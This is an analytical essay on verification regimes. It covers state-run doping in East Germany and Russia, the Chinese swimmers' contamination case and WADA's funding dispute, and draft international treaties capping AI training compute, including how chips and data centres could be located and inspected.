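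Most of the evidence came out only after the East German government fell in late 1989. Sports officials destroyed or collected many of the files, but some survived at the army's medical academy in Bad Saarow, where Franke and Berendonk obtained secret doctoral theses that described steroid experiments on athletes. In late 1990 Franke joined a committee evaluating East German research institutes and copied classified papers he found in the process. Höppner sold some of the most incriminating documents to the magazine *Stern*.

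Officials apparently took care to destroy every copy of the 1974 plan, but the Stasi had made its own copy a few days before the commission approved the plan. That copy survived in the Stasi's files and shows that the decision came from the top of the government.

By 1997, researchers had found more than 150 documents describing the drug programmes of over 400 athletes. The Los Angeles Times (1991) reported that the athletes in the files included four gold medallists from the 1988 Olympics. But Franke and Berendonk wrote in 1997 that sports bodies had not withdrawn any medals or erased any sporting records.

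Competition results gave another clue about doping that did not depend on East German files. After testing outside competition began in 1989, the world's best women's throws became shorter. The winning women's shot put at the 1996 Atlanta Olympics would have placed sixth in 1980, almost two metres behind first place. Franke and Berendonk take this as a sign that doping had declined. Better testing may not be the only cause, because the East German sports system collapsed at about the same time. Performances also cannot show which athletes doped.

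### Russia's disappearing positives

In May 2016 Grigory Rodchenkov, the former director of Moscow's anti-doping laboratory, told the *New York Times* that Russia had cheated its way through the drug tests at the 2014 Winter Games in Sochi. WADA appointed Richard McLaren, a Canadian law professor, to investigate, and gave him 57 days. McLaren (2016), in *The Independent Person Report*, confirmed the main points of the story and found a larger scheme behind it. From at least late 2011 until August 2015, the Moscow laboratory had reported positive samples as negative on the orders of the Ministry of Sport. McLaren called this the "Disappearing Positive Methodology" and described how it worked:

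1. When a first screen suggested that a sample was positive, laboratory staff stopped work. They sent the bottle number, along with the athlete's sex and sport, to a liaison who worked with the ministry.
2. The liaison asked RUSADA, Russia's national anti-doping agency, which athlete had given the sample.
3. Yuri Nagornykh, the deputy sports minister, received the name, consulted sports officials and coaches, and answered "save" or "quarantine".
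4. For a "save", the laboratory did no further analysis. It entered a negative result in WADA's database and changed its own records to match.
5. For a "quarantine", the laboratory completed the analysis in the normal way.

The anonymous forms gave no protection in Russia, because RUSADA had the athletes' names and shared them with the ministry.

McLaren catalogued 643 positive screens, including 139 from athletics and 117 from weightlifting, and found orders for 577 of them. More than half of the orders for Russian athletes were "save", and these tended to go to medal winners and promising athletes. For foreigners, 88% of the orders were "quarantine". The laboratory therefore continued to report genuine positives, which made it appear to be doing its job.

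McLaren's *The Independent Person 2nd Report* (December 2016) raised the number of positive tests reported as negative from 312 to more than 500. McLaren concluded that over 1,000 Russian athletes had taken part in the cover-up or benefited from it. They came from more than thirty sports, according to the IWF's *McLaren Report Part 2* (2016). The evidence on individuals was less complete. McLaren sent WADA information on 695 Russian athletes but did not assess whether it was enough to prove a violation by any of them.

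Russia had its own version of the East German departure control. In the weeks before the 2012 London Olympics, the Moscow laboratory tested athletes to see whether the drugs had cleared their bodies. McLaren found lists of 78 athletes who went through this "washout testing", 15 of whom won medals. No Russian tested positive in London, although retests had caught 11 by the end of 2016.

Rodchenkov was well placed to help athletes avoid drug tests because he also developed the tests. In 2012 he published a way to detect long-lasting traces of steroids, including the Oral-Turinabol that some Russian coaches still used. The same year, he devised a mixture of three other steroids, oxandrolone, methenolone and trenbolone, that was detectable for only a very short time. McLaren reports that it became known as the "Duchess" cocktail.

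### Swapping urine at Sochi

A laboratory can safely report a positive sample as negative only if no other laboratory analyses it. In autumn 2012 WADA asked Moscow to send 67 stored samples to Lausanne. Rodchenkov knew that ten of them contained banned drugs. He replaced the urine in those athletes' A bottles but couldn't open the sealed B bottles. The FSB, Russia's security service, then looked for a way to remove the caps without visible damage, and first succeeded in February 2013. Officials tried the method that July at the World University Games in Kazan.

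At Sochi, independent observers would be watching the laboratory, so its staff could not simply enter false results. They planned to replace the urine before they analysed it. A list drawn up before the Games named 37 athletes who had permission to use the cocktail. These athletes had collected their own urine at times when they expected it to be clean, and the FSB stored it in a freezer next to the Sochi laboratory. During the Games, the team worked at night:

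1. Someone in the secure part of the laboratory passed an athlete's A and B bottles through a hole in the wall to a room outside the secure area. McLaren calls this the "mouse hole".
2. An FSB officer took the B bottle away and brought it back open.
3. The team poured out the dirty urine and refilled both bottles with the athlete's own thawed urine. Rodchenkov added salt or water so that its density matched the figure recorded when the athlete gave the sample.
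4. The bottles went back through the hole, ready for analysis in the morning.

When the allegations came out, the Russian sports ministry said it was "certain" that doping control at Sochi had been transparent and pointed to the foreign experts and independent observers, according to Sports Illustrated's *'60 Minutes:' WADA received 200 emails from whistleblower* (2016). The observers may well have seen a laboratory working correctly, since it was running genuine tests on urine that had been swapped.

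None of McLaren's witnesses had seen anyone remove a cap, so he looked for physical evidence. A toolmark expert opened unused Sochi bottles, leaving scratches visible only under a microscope. The expert then examined 33 B bottles from athletes on the list and found similar marks in all of them. In a larger group that included women's ice hockey players, six samples had more salt than a healthy person's urine can contain, and two had too little. Samples from two of the hockey players contained male DNA.

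DNA tests on the athletes named on the list found no mismatches. This fitted Rodchenkov's account, because the replacement urine was the athletes' own. For the same reason, a DNA test could not expose a swap that had gone to plan.

The team had less time in December 2014, when WADA announced that it would collect samples from the Moscow laboratory. Rodchenkov destroyed 1,417 older samples. The samples WADA would take included 37 that the laboratory had falsely reported as negative. Nagornykh promised to send "magicians", which Rodchenkov took to mean the FSB. By the next morning the bottles that needed new urine were open, and laboratory staff refilled them with whatever clean urine they could find, sometimes mixing urine from two people.

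McLaren later obtained 26 of the 37 samples, and DNA tests found mismatches or other inconsistencies in ten. The toolmark expert first examined 13 of the bottles, without knowing which one Rodchenkov said nobody had opened. The expert found scratches on every bottle except that one. A random guess would have picked the right bottle only one time in 13, so the result strongly supports Rodchenkov's account.

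### Warnings to WADA

WADA had heard about doping in Russia long before Rodchenkov spoke to the press. Vitaly Stepanov joined RUSADA in 2008. Officials told him some athletes did not need testing, and athletes and coaches offered him bribes to get rid of positive tests. He told WADA staff about this at the Vancouver Winter Games in February 2010, according to Play the Game's *When the silence of sport was broken*, and afterwards sent WADA about 200 e-mails and 50 letters. Anchorage Daily News' *Even with a confession of cheating, the world's doping watchdog did nothing* (2016) reports that WADA often answered only "Message received".

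In December 2012 another insider wrote to WADA. Darya Pishchalnikova, who had won a silver medal in the discus in London, said that she had doped at the direction of Russian officials and that Rodchenkov was swapping urine samples. A WADA lawyer called her claims "relatively precise". WADA nevertheless forwarded her e-mail to athletics officials, including some of the Russians she had accused. Four months later, the Russian athletics federation banned her for ten years.

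WADA officials give several reasons for not acting on such reports. The agency had about 70 staff, no investigator until September 2011, and no explicit power to investigate until a new Code took effect in 2015. Howman, then its director general, recalled thinking, "We don't want to be the police." A spokesman added that giving Stepanov's information to Russian investigators could have put him and his wife in danger. That concern is reasonable, but WADA was not as cautious with Pishchalnikova.

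Arne Ljungqvist, a WADA vice president from 2008 to 2013, thinks the agency could have investigated. He says it considered penalties against Russia but dropped the matter because it was "too politically infected". The governments and sports bodies that control WADA both had something to lose. Russia also gave WADA $1.14 million over three years on top of its annual dues, though the agency says extra donations never bring special treatment.

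Jack Robertson, the investigator WADA hired in 2011, told ProPublica that Craig Reedie, the agency's president from 2014, "had to be literally pressured into every investigation". Robertson put the Stepanovs in touch with Hajo Seppelt, a reporter for the German broadcaster ARD, and also gave Seppelt information. Robertson said he had Howman's permission but had played down his aim of producing a story that WADA could not ignore.

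Stepanov's wife, Yuliya Stepanova, was an 800-metre runner who had doped. In 2013 she received a two-year ban for abnormalities in her biological passport. She secretly recorded other athletes talking about the drugs they used, and ARD broadcast its film in December 2014. WADA disputes much of Robertson's account and points out that it opened a $1.4 million investigation within seven business days of the film. That does not explain why nearly five years passed between Stepanov's first report and the broadcast. In November 2015 the investigators reported widespread, state-supported doping in Russian athletics.

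The Stepanovs left Russia and went into hiding in the United States. Stepanova also lost her salary as a police officer, a job she had never done. An athletics taskforce wanted officials to consider her return to competition "favourably", according to *Russland und Doping*, and the athletics federation cleared her to compete as a neutral. The IOC then ruled that no Russian who had served a doping ban could compete at the 2016 Games in Rio, which kept her out. Two people familiar with the decision told ProPublica they believed the IOC had designed the rule to exclude her. More than 250 other Russians already had clearance to compete.

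Rodchenkov came forward under more pressure. The 2015 investigation placed him "at the heart" of the doping, and he resigned the day after WADA suspended his laboratory. He moved to the United States, where he has lived in hiding. McLaren judged him a reliable witness partly because he risked deportation if he lied, but mainly because the forensic evidence supported him. Russia dismissed Nagornykh and two other officials after McLaren's first report, while Vitaly Mutko, the sports minister, became deputy prime minister.

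### Why athletes stay silent

WADA later commissioned research on what stops people from reporting doping. For *Blowing the whistle on doping in sport through evidence-informed policy making* (2019), Erickson, Backhouse and Patterson interviewed and surveyed international athletes and coaches in the United States and the United Kingdom. Most felt responsible for reporting doping and said they would. But they did not know which organisations to trust or whether anyone acted on tips, and most had never heard of WADA's whistleblower programme. They also worried about accusing an innocent person, ending another athlete's career and damaging their own.

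Erickson and colleagues describe a conflict between fairness, which favours reporting doping, and loyalty to a teammate or coach. They cite earlier work in which an athlete's relationship with the doper influenced the decision to report more than any duty to an organisation did. According to The Conversation, three people who had reported doping told the researchers that doing so had harmed them emotionally, financially and personally.

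The athletes and coaches in the study worked in countries where the government did not run the doping. A Russian athlete had the same reasons to stay silent and might also have had to fear the security service, so speaking out was probably harder in Russia than the study suggests.

WADA has since set up a reporting platform called Speak Up and a policy on protecting its users. In 2019 Erickson and colleagues counted similar platforms at 26 of 35 international federations but only 24 of 141 national agencies. A platform run by the national agency would not have helped Stepanov, because the agency was his employer and was part of the scheme. The Code's ban on retaliation would not have helped him much either, because a sports tribunal has no power over a security service.

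The main reward for informing is a shorter ban, or none, for an offender who helps prove someone else's violation. People like Stepanov, who had no ban to shorten, get nothing from this. Stepanova was entitled to a reduction but never asked for one, according to Robertson. In 2020 the United States passed the Rodchenkov Anti-Doping Act, which makes it a crime to conspire to dope at major international competitions. Under the Act, organisers of doping can be sent to prison, a penalty that sport's own rules cannot impose.

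### The Moscow data and the four rowers

Proving that the scheme existed was easier than proving who had doped. In late 2017 the IOC disqualified 43 Russians from the Sochi Games, and most of them appealed. In February 2018 CAS ruled on 39 of the cases. It cleared 28 athletes because the evidence against them was insufficient. It upheld the findings against the other 11 but reduced their lifetime Olympic bans to exclusion from the 2018 Games. CAS stressed that its task was to judge individuals, not to decide whether there had been a scheme.

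The results show a weakness in the physical evidence. Scratches on a cap suggest that someone opened the bottle, but not that the athlete had taken a drug or knew of the swap. The original urine, which could have proved doping, had been thrown away.

The Moscow laboratory's internal database recorded the results of the first screens, so it was likely to provide better evidence. McLaren had asked for the data in 2016 but did not get it, and Russian investigators had sealed off the stored samples. In 2017 a whistleblower gave WADA a copy of the database. In 2018 WADA reinstated RUSADA on condition that Russia hand over the laboratory's original data, which a WADA team copied in January 2019.

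WADA then compared the two copies. Hundreds of suspicious results in the whistleblower's copy were missing from the one Russia supplied. Someone had deleted or altered files, in some cases only weeks before the handover, and planted messages that appeared to incriminate Rodchenkov. Without the earlier copy, WADA would have found it much harder to discover what was missing.

In December 2019 WADA barred Russia from competing under its own name and flag at the Olympics and world championships for four years. A year later, CAS agreed that Russian authorities had manipulated the data but halved the period to two years, partly for the sake of the next generation of athletes. Russians who met the conditions could still compete as neutrals.

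Cases based on the data have continued for years. The International Testing Agency's *The ITA acknowledges the CAS ADD decision sanctioning four rowers* describes a case against four rowers over samples from June and July 2014. The laboratory's data and McLaren's reports established that the rowers' urine had contained the three steroids in Rodchenkov's cocktail. The agency charged the rowers on 13 April 2021, and the anti-doping division of CAS found against them on 13 April 2026.

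All four lost their results from mid-2014 to the end of 2015. Three also received bans of two years and three months, but CAS counted the bans from the date of the charges, so they expired in July 2023, almost three years before the decision. A penalty this late would have done almost nothing to deter an athlete weighing the risks in 2014.

### When the inspected party runs the laboratory

A negative result is informative only if the laboratory would have reported a positive one. Suppose that 40% of a team dopes, and that an honest laboratory catches half of the dopers and never accuses a clean athlete. The share of dopers among those who pass is

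(0.4 × 0.5) / (0.4 × 0.5 + 0.6) = 25%

If the laboratory passes everyone, the share remains 40%, but an outsider who trusts the laboratory will conclude from the results that the team is cleaner than it is.

More sensitive instruments make doping easier to hide if the state controls them. They helped the laboratories in Kreischa and Moscow predict more accurately which athletes would pass tests abroad, and so decide when an athlete should stop taking a drug or stay at home. Sealed bottles and anonymous forms did not prevent this, because each relied on someone in the testing chain being independent of the state.

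The proof came from people who left and from records that the governments had failed to destroy or alter. Both programmes needed written records to track doses, test results and protected athletes. Outsiders got this evidence only after the East German state collapsed and Russian insiders broke with their government, and testing more athletes would not have revealed it.

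## The Chinese swimmers' case, WADA's unpaid dues and the Enhanced Games

In January 2021, 23 swimmers tested positive for a banned heart drug at a national championship in China. The Beijing laboratory, unlike the one in Moscow, entered the positives in WADA's database, where no one can delete them. Yet none of the swimmers received a ban, some won medals at the Tokyo Olympics that summer, and the public heard nothing until 2024. WADA's largest government funder has since withheld three years of dues over the agency's handling of the case.

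### Traces in a hotel kitchen

The drug was trimetazidine, which may protect cells that are short of oxygen. WADA put it on the prohibited list in 2014 and by 2021 had banned it both in and out of competition. Testers took 60 urine samples from 39 swimmers, and 28 were positive. The amounts were tiny, below one nanogram (a billionth of a gram) per millilitre in 22 of the 28 positive samples and 1.7 nanograms per millilitre in the highest.

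The China Anti-Doping Agency (CHINADA) soon decided that these were not ordinary doping cases. According to *Investigation Report* (Cottier, 2024), an independent review that WADA commissioned, CHINADA questioned swimmers, gave the drug to volunteers to see how their bodies cleared it, and asked the public authorities to search the hotel where all the swimmers except the local club's had stayed. The authorities took 910 samples there and found traces of trimetazidine on carts that held seasoning containers, in a kitchen drain and in a ventilation hood. On 15 June 2021 CHINADA concluded that the swimmers had unknowingly eaten contaminated food and that none had committed a doping violation.

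The investigation never found the source of the trimetazidine. More than two months after the championship, the authorities detected none in the food or inside the containers. They could not identify any hotel staff who took the drug, and the nearest factory that made it was over 200 kilometres away.

### Why WADA did not appeal

WADA could have challenged the decision at CAS until 4 August. CHINADA had written to WADA in March and April and sent it a draft decision on 31 May, but WADA does not act on such cases until it receives the final decision.

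WADA's own scientists doubted the contamination explanation. Olivier Rabin, the science director, estimated that the swimmers with the highest readings must have swallowed "a few micrograms", which he thought was a lot for contamination. His colleague Irene Mazzoni found the explanation hard to believe because the traces in the kitchen were so small. But neither could rule it out, and WADA's outside lawyers advised that an appeal would probably fail. The swimming federation, then called FINA, filed an appeal to avoid missing its own deadline and withdrew it a week later. WADA closed the case on 31 July, about a week after the Olympic swimming events began.

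WADA later explained its reasons in a fact sheet, which Sport Integrity Australia's *WADA on contamination case involving Chinese swimmers* reproduces. The swimmers came from different regions and clubs and had different coaches, yet they all tested positive at the same meet and at very low levels. Three swimmers who had stayed elsewhere all tested negative. Several others went from negative to positive within hours, which WADA considered incompatible with deliberate doping, even in small doses.

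In 2018, anti-doping authorities had already attributed positive tests for trimetazidine by an American swimmer and a Russian bobsledder to contamination. But nobody had yet recorded a group contamination with the drug.

### Evidence that fits both explanations

Some of WADA's reasons are weaker than they look. Cottier asked Xavier Declèves, a professor of pharmacokinetics (how the body absorbs and clears drugs) in Paris, to assess the results. Declèves pointed out that most readings were close to 0.1 nanograms per millilitre, the smallest amount the laboratory could detect. A swimmer who drank a lot of water before one test and little before the next could go from negative to positive without taking anything in between, so the day-to-day changes could not be used to tell contamination from doping.

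Declèves ruled out an effective dose during the championship. The traces could have come from contamination or from a course of treatment that had ended 5 to 11 days earlier, and he saw no pharmacokinetic reason to prefer either explanation. But he thought other facts favoured contamination, including that the swimmers shared a hotel and came from different clubs.

The comparison between hotels rests on just three people. Of the 39 swimmers tested, 16 had no positive result. If the hotel had nothing to do with it, the chance that three swimmers picked at random would all be among those 16 is

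(16/39) × (15/38) × (14/37) ≈ 6%

That is modest evidence for contamination. There is a little more for the one swimmer who tested positive on all three days, though it doesn't bear on the other 22. That swimmer had tested negative on 22 December, ten days before the first positive, which left little time to take a course of the drug and then clear most of it.

USADA, WADA's most persistent critic, replied that "athletes who stay together may dope together". USADA also said that WADA had received intelligence about doping by Chinese swimmers in the summer of 2021. It added that WADA had closed an investigation in mid-2020 into a credible whistleblower's account of systematic trimetazidine use in China many years earlier.

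How much an observer should change their mind depends on how well each explanation predicts the evidence:

odds of contamination afterwards = odds beforehand × *L*

Here *L* is the probability of seeing the evidence if the swimmers were contaminated, divided by its probability if they had doped. On Declèves's assessment, *L* for the urine results is about 1, so seeing them would leave someone's confidence in contamination where it began, whether that was 80% or 20%. The traces in the kitchen should raise that confidence, but only to the extent that the person trusts the Chinese authorities who collected them.

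### The rules that CHINADA did not apply

Whether or not the food was contaminated, CHINADA departed from the Code. Trimetazidine is not one of the "specified" substances, so a positive test requires an immediate provisional suspension, but CHINADA suspended nobody. It also did not formally notify the swimmers of their results, hold a hearing or make any public disclosure, and the swimmers kept any medals and prize money from the championship. Pierre Ducret, a lawyer who advised Cottier, called these departures significant, fundamental and particularly serious.

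CHINADA also gathered the evidence of contamination for all 23 swimmers, although strict liability requires athletes to prove such a claim themselves. Critics contrasted this with the case of Kamila Valieva, a Russian figure skater who received a four-year ban for the same drug. Patel, Haberlin-Chambers and Brecker, in *The Anti-Doping Dilemma* (2026), note that the swimmers went unpunished on an explanation that nobody outside China had independently verified. The comparison has limits, since Valieva could not point to 22 other athletes who had tested positive at the same event.

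In a line-by-line answer to WADA's fact sheet, USADA adds that CHINADA began its investigation more than two weeks after the laboratory reported the positives. The results had already taken two months to reach the database, and each week of delay made it harder to find out what had been in the kitchen. The laboratory had frozen the samples for 30 days as a precaution against COVID-19, but Ducret calculated that even with this delay it should have reported the results within 50 days of receiving the samples.

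### The press reports and the review

The *New York Times* and the German broadcaster ARD revealed the case in April 2024, as The Canberra Times' *Chinese Olympic swimmers face at least eight drug tests* recounts. Informants had told WADA's investigators in 2022 and 2023 that Chinese swimmers had escaped proceedings. The investigators replied that WADA already knew of the cases and had dealt with them. USADA passed on one of these tips in 2023 and, according to Cottier, did not respond when WADA said it would welcome any new information.

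Within days of the press reports, WADA asked Eric Cottier, a Swiss former prosecutor and judge, whether it had favoured China and whether its decision not to appeal had been reasonable. Cottier's *Summary Report* (2024), published in July before the Paris Olympics, found no sign of favouritism or outside interference and called the decision "indisputably reasonable". To win at CAS, WADA would have needed strong evidence that contamination was improbable, and it had none. Cottier also thought that bringing 23 athletes before a court six months after the tests would have been disproportionate when nobody had given them the rights of an accused person.

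His full report was more critical of both agencies. WADA had no organised file on the case and no formal record of why it had closed it. Cottier wrote that WADA's silence about CHINADA's breaches was "hardly compatible" with its role as guardian of the rules. When he presented the report to WADA's executive committee, he called the breaches regrettable but said they did not change the outcome, according to *Investigation report in relation to 28 positive tests for Trimetazidine* (2024). The committee set up a working group to consider changes.

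WADA and USADA each described the report accurately and found support in it. ABC News' *Lawyer says Chinese doping case handled 'reasonably'* quotes WADA's director general, Olivier Niggli, who stressed that Cottier had found no bias. USADA's chief executive, Travis Tygart, said the report "clearly shows that China did not follow the rules" and that WADA's management had done nothing about it.

The review's independence is harder to settle. WADA chose Cottier and wrote his questions, which weakened the appearance of independence, as Swimming World's *WADA-Appointed Independent Prosecutor Exonerates WADA in Chinese Doping Case* observed. In WADA's favour, forensic experts from the University of Lausanne had full access to its database and concluded that Cottier's file was complete. However, WADA's initial document search, which the experts then checked, covered only March to August 2021, so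 it would not have found an investigation that closed in mid-2020.

Cottier's questions also did not cover whether the swimmers had doped. The swimming federation, by then renamed World Aquatics, held its own review. Its *Report of the Anti Doping Review Committee* states that the committee was not asked whether CHINADA's decision was right or whether CHINADA had followed the Code. Both reviews examined how sports bodies had handled the Chinese evidence, and neither collected new evidence.

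WADA could reasonably decide, on the evidence it had, that it would lose an argument about contamination. Its failure to object when CHINADA neither suspended the swimmers nor disclosed the case is much harder to defend, because CHINADA's own file clearly showed both breaches. If the case had been public in 2021, the swimmers' rivals could at least have questioned the contamination explanation before racing them in Tokyo.

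### Washington stops paying

The United States did not pay its 2024 dues to WADA by the 31 December deadline. It had threatened to withhold money unless WADA reformed, according to Front Office Sports' *Government Didn't Pay 2024 Dues to World Anti-Doping Agency*. The US has not paid since, under either President Biden or President Trump. Its unpaid dues total $11.4 million, with $3,624,983 for 2024, $3,842,482 for 2025 and $3,957,756 for 2026, according to Mile A Minute's *WADA's 2027 budget rises to $56.3 million* (2026).

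Under WADA's statutes, a country that does not pay its dues loses its government seats on the executive committee and the foundation board. The United States lost its executive committee seat on 1 January 2025, so it no longer had a direct say in the reforms it was demanding.

In September 2026 the committee voted to bar a host country's anti-doping agency from planning tests or choosing whom to test at the Olympics. The rule takes effect in January 2027, so it will apply to the 2028 Games in Los Angeles. The White House drug policy director, Sara Carter, objected that it would raise costs and create logistical problems. She had to ask the IOC's representatives to vote against it, but the committee approved it unanimously, according to Xinhua's *WADA tightens Olympic anti-doping rules despite US opposition* (2026).

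Congress had already set aside $3.7 million for WADA in a spending law signed in February 2026, on the condition that outside auditors review the agency before the money is released, Carveth reports. WADA rejected the demand during the Winter Olympics that month and called on the United States to pay. An audit might answer some doubts that a review commissioned by WADA could not. But if WADA accepted one government's conditions, others could set their own, including governments whose athletes it is investigating.

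WADA and the IOC have put pressure on the United States in turn. After the US Department of Justice opened a criminal investigation into the swimmers' case, the IOC added a clause to Utah's contract for the 2034 Winter Olympics. The clause requires the United States to recognise WADA's "supreme authority" or risk losing the Games, according to *Is Salt Lake City on Thin Ice*, an article from Villanova University. WADA has also considered a rule that could keep officials of non-paying countries away from major events, possibly including US officials in Los Angeles. Its executive committee postponed the decision in March 2026.

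### What the missing money has cut

WADA's board approved a 2027 budget of $56.3 million on 26 November 2026, 8.5% more than its forecast for 2026. Most of the increase comes from additional government funding and an agreed annual rise in contributions. The total is still below the $57.5 million that WADA planned for 2025 before it revised its spending.

The agency ran a deficit of $3.1 million in 2024. It then restricted travel, moved meetings online, left jobs unfilled, and postponed or cancelled projects. It has also cut research funding, including some grants planned for 2026. The research cuts are damaging because new tests shorten the detection lag for drugs that laboratories cannot yet find.

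The losses could double, because the Olympic movement matches what governments pay. Unpaid US dues for 2026 equal nearly 8% of that year's forecast budget. If the Olympic movement withheld the same amount, the shortfall would be about 15% of the budget. WADA's chief operating officer, Stuart Kemp, told the board that the consequences "could be severe" if the budget did not make up for such reductions.

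Russia has not paid either, but says it has tried. It blames international sanctions and says a bank in Luxembourg may have frozen the $1.27 million it sent in December 2024 for the previous year's dues. Dozens of other countries also owed money in October, though many owed small sums. By September, WADA had received 88% of the government dues it had invoiced for 2026. Niggli told the Astana meeting that he had exchanged letters with Washington in the previous two weeks, and asked other governments to urge the United States to return.

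### Leaving the rules altogether

The United States still sends its athletes to competitions under WADA's rules, despite its complaints. The Enhanced Games, which private organisers planned to hold in Las Vegas in May 2026, offered athletes a way to compete outside those rules. The event expressly permits doping, as Wassong notes, so its organisers have no ban to enforce and nobody has to prove who took what.

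Federations cannot stop an athlete from entering a private event, but they can refuse to have that athlete back. World Aquatics adopted a rule in June 2025 that allows it to exclude people who take part in such events or support them. The threat is much stronger for a young swimmer who still hopes to reach the Olympics than for one who is about to retire or is already serving a ban.

Patel and colleagues suggest that, because of the Enhanced Games, anti-doping bodies must now persuade athletes and the public that the ban is worth keeping, as well as detect new drugs. Cases like the Chinese swimmers' make this harder, because athletes who believe that rivals escape punishment have less reason to accept tests and whereabouts reports.

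### Who pays the verifier and who supplies its facts

Some of WADA's largest government funders are the countries it has had most reason to investigate. In 2020 the United States paid $2.7 million, Russia $1.0 million and China $0.5 million, according to a White House report that USADA hosts. All three were among the ten largest national contributors. *The US has exposed the World Anti-Doping Agency's precarious funding model* (2025), published on johansen.se, describes how WADA sought private funding for the first time when it needed more money to investigate Russian doping, because it could not reasonably ask Russia.

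WADA also depends on national agencies for evidence. It could question CHINADA's account of the hotel, but it had no samples of its own from the kitchen. When a verifier relies on facts from the party under inspection, other members can accept the verdict only if they trust the verifier's judgement. WADA had kept the case private and left no formal record of its reasons, so a member with doubts had little to check.

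A small member that loses trust in the verifier has little leverage, since its dues are so small. Benin's for 2026 were $1,365. A large member can withhold enough money to reduce the verifier's research and investigations, which leaves the verifier less able to collect its own evidence and more dependent on what its members choose to supply. The verifier can take away that member's vote but cannot force it to pay.

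## A cap on training compute agreed between states

Researchers have drafted several agreements under which states would cap training compute, but no state has adopted one. One of the most detailed drafts comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation that wants to halt the development of superintelligence until it can be made safe. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a fifteen-article treaty under which the United States and China would lead a coalition of states. They acknowledge that the political will for it does not yet exist.

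### The MIRI draft

The draft bans any training run above 10^24 FLOP. Runs between 10^22 and 10^24 FLOP need approval in advance, and smaller ones need none. Nobody may train an existing model further with more than 10^23 FLOP. The definition of training includes reinforcement learning, which a limit on pretraining loss would miss.

The proposed cap is low. The largest training runs have probably exceeded 10^26 FLOP, a hundred times the cap, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. Scher and colleagues counted 50 to 100 models already above the cap in mid-2025. They set it low because nobody knows how much compute a dangerous model would take, and to leave a margin for better algorithms.

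The draft counts chips in units of the H100, an AI chip designed by Nvidia. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a facility that the host country has declared to a central technical body. Sixteen H100s need about a week to reach 10^22 FLOP and two years to reach 10^24, so someone with fewer chips could not easily break the cap.

Each country would have 120 days to find and register its clusters. It would then update the register at least every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips. It would also have to ban research into better training methods and more efficient chips, since either could undermine the cap.

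*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares this draft with seven other proposals. Only four of the eight give a number for the cap, and MIRI's is the lowest. Al Ramiah and colleagues would ban runs above 10^25 FLOP, while Miotti and colleagues would allow runs of up to 10^27, as would Aguirre. The draft treaty in *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) was one of few concrete proposals when it appeared, and the field has grown quickly since then.

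Seven of the eight proposals include on-site inspectors, and seven include a registry of chip locations. Only MIRI's proposal would gather chips into monitored facilities. Two proposals offer no method of finding hidden sites. Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that the proposals focus more on controlling known chips than on finding unknown ones, although finding unknown chips is the task most likely to become impossible if the cap has to be lowered.

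### Finding the chips

New chips are easier to track. Besides TSMC, the supply chain depends on the Dutch company ASML, the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced processors, and on three firms that make the special memory AI chips need. Inspectors at a few factories could follow each chip to a registered data centre. If that failed, governments could halt production. Anti-doping officials have never had a comparable point of control, because a single chemist can make a new steroid.

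Chips already in use are harder to account for. The research group Epoch AI traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them, but it located only 15% of the total in specific buildings. It relied on public sources and looked only for large sites, so governments could do better. Koopmanschap and Barten expect about a million chips would remain unaccounted for even after more tracing, and they treat that number as a rough upper limit on the size of a hidden cluster.

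A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and needs cooling equipment that is unusual for a building of its size. In one test, software for finding data centres found every site above 10 megawatts and missed all four below that size. A site with 1,000 H100s has cooling equipment much like a hospital's, and one with 100 fits in a 12-metre container.

| Size of site (H100s) | Time to reach 10^24 FLOP | Detection by satellite |
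|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 3 hours | Reliable |
| 10,000 | 1.2 days | Mostly reliable |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Unreliable |
| 100 | 117 days | Not feasible |

*Times are from Scher and colleagues. The last column summarises Koopmanschap and Barten's analysis and assumes that nobody is trying to hide the site.*

A site that satellites may well miss could therefore exceed MIRI's cap in less than two weeks. The same 1,000 chips would need more than 30 years to exceed a cap of 10^27 FLOP. A higher cap is much easier to verify, but it would allow models far more capable than the ones MIRI wants to prevent.

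For smaller sites, the draft relies on sales records, electricity data, police work and interviews with the people who build and maintain data centres. Its targets are to monitor all clusters above 10,000 H100s on the first day, those above 100 by day 100, and the rest within two years. The early targets look plausible for sites that owners declare. Koopmanschap and Barten think a state could conceal even sites with 10,000 to 100,000 H100s, though the larger ones would be difficult to hide.

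Satellites can observe a country without its permission or any new disclosure from it. The register would require each government to reveal the location, type and number of its chips, including those that its armed forces and intelligence agencies use.

### Establishing what the chips are doing

Once inspectors know where the chips are, they have to distinguish training from ordinary use, such as answering customers' questions. The draft gives inspectors continuous access to registered sites, along with cameras and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. Operators would declare what they run, and the technical body could rerun some of the work to check. Training with current methods needs much faster connections between chips than running a finished model does, so inspectors could also limit the speed of those connections.

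A developer that wanted to train a model with more than 10^22 FLOP would submit its training code and an estimate of the compute, and let inspectors examine its data. American and Chinese inspectors at the site would both have to approve the run in writing. They would check that the code used only methods on an approved list.

The simplest of these measures are available now. Inspectors can watch a building and have its power cut if they can't tell what its chips are doing. Chips that reliably report their own activity will take longer. Scher and colleagues adopt an estimate that it would take two to five years to develop chips that a state could not easily tamper with, and more time to produce them or modify old ones. They had seen no significant progress towards such chips in the year after that estimate appeared.

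Checking how chips are used would expose more secrets than locating them. The draft agreement would bar inspectors from taking away storage devices or data, and it would allow more automated checks and fewer foreign visitors at the most sensitive sites. But it also requires the technical body to pass everything it receives, unfiltered, to the American and Chinese governments. That would include developers' training code, so the requirement is hard to reconcile with the body's duty to protect commercial and state secrets. A government that wanted to break the agreement would also have good reason to do so at military sites, where checks would be lighter.

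The plan also relies on a judgement from August 2025 that running existing models could do little to bring superintelligence closer. METR has since found that the abilities most relevant to AI research are improving rapidly. If existing models can do much of that research, inspectors would need to know what people are using them for, as well as whether anyone is training a new one. Scher and colleagues say it is unclear how difficult that would be.

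### Responding to a breach

A country that suspects another of cheating would first ask for an explanation, due within five days. It could then request a challenge inspection of a suspected site. If the agreement's Executive Council approved, the accused country would have to open the site within 24 hours. For a confirmed breach, the Council could impose extra monitoring, require the country to give up chips or call for sanctions. The draft's last resort is "protective actions", which include cyberattacks, the seizure of chips and military strikes on data centres.

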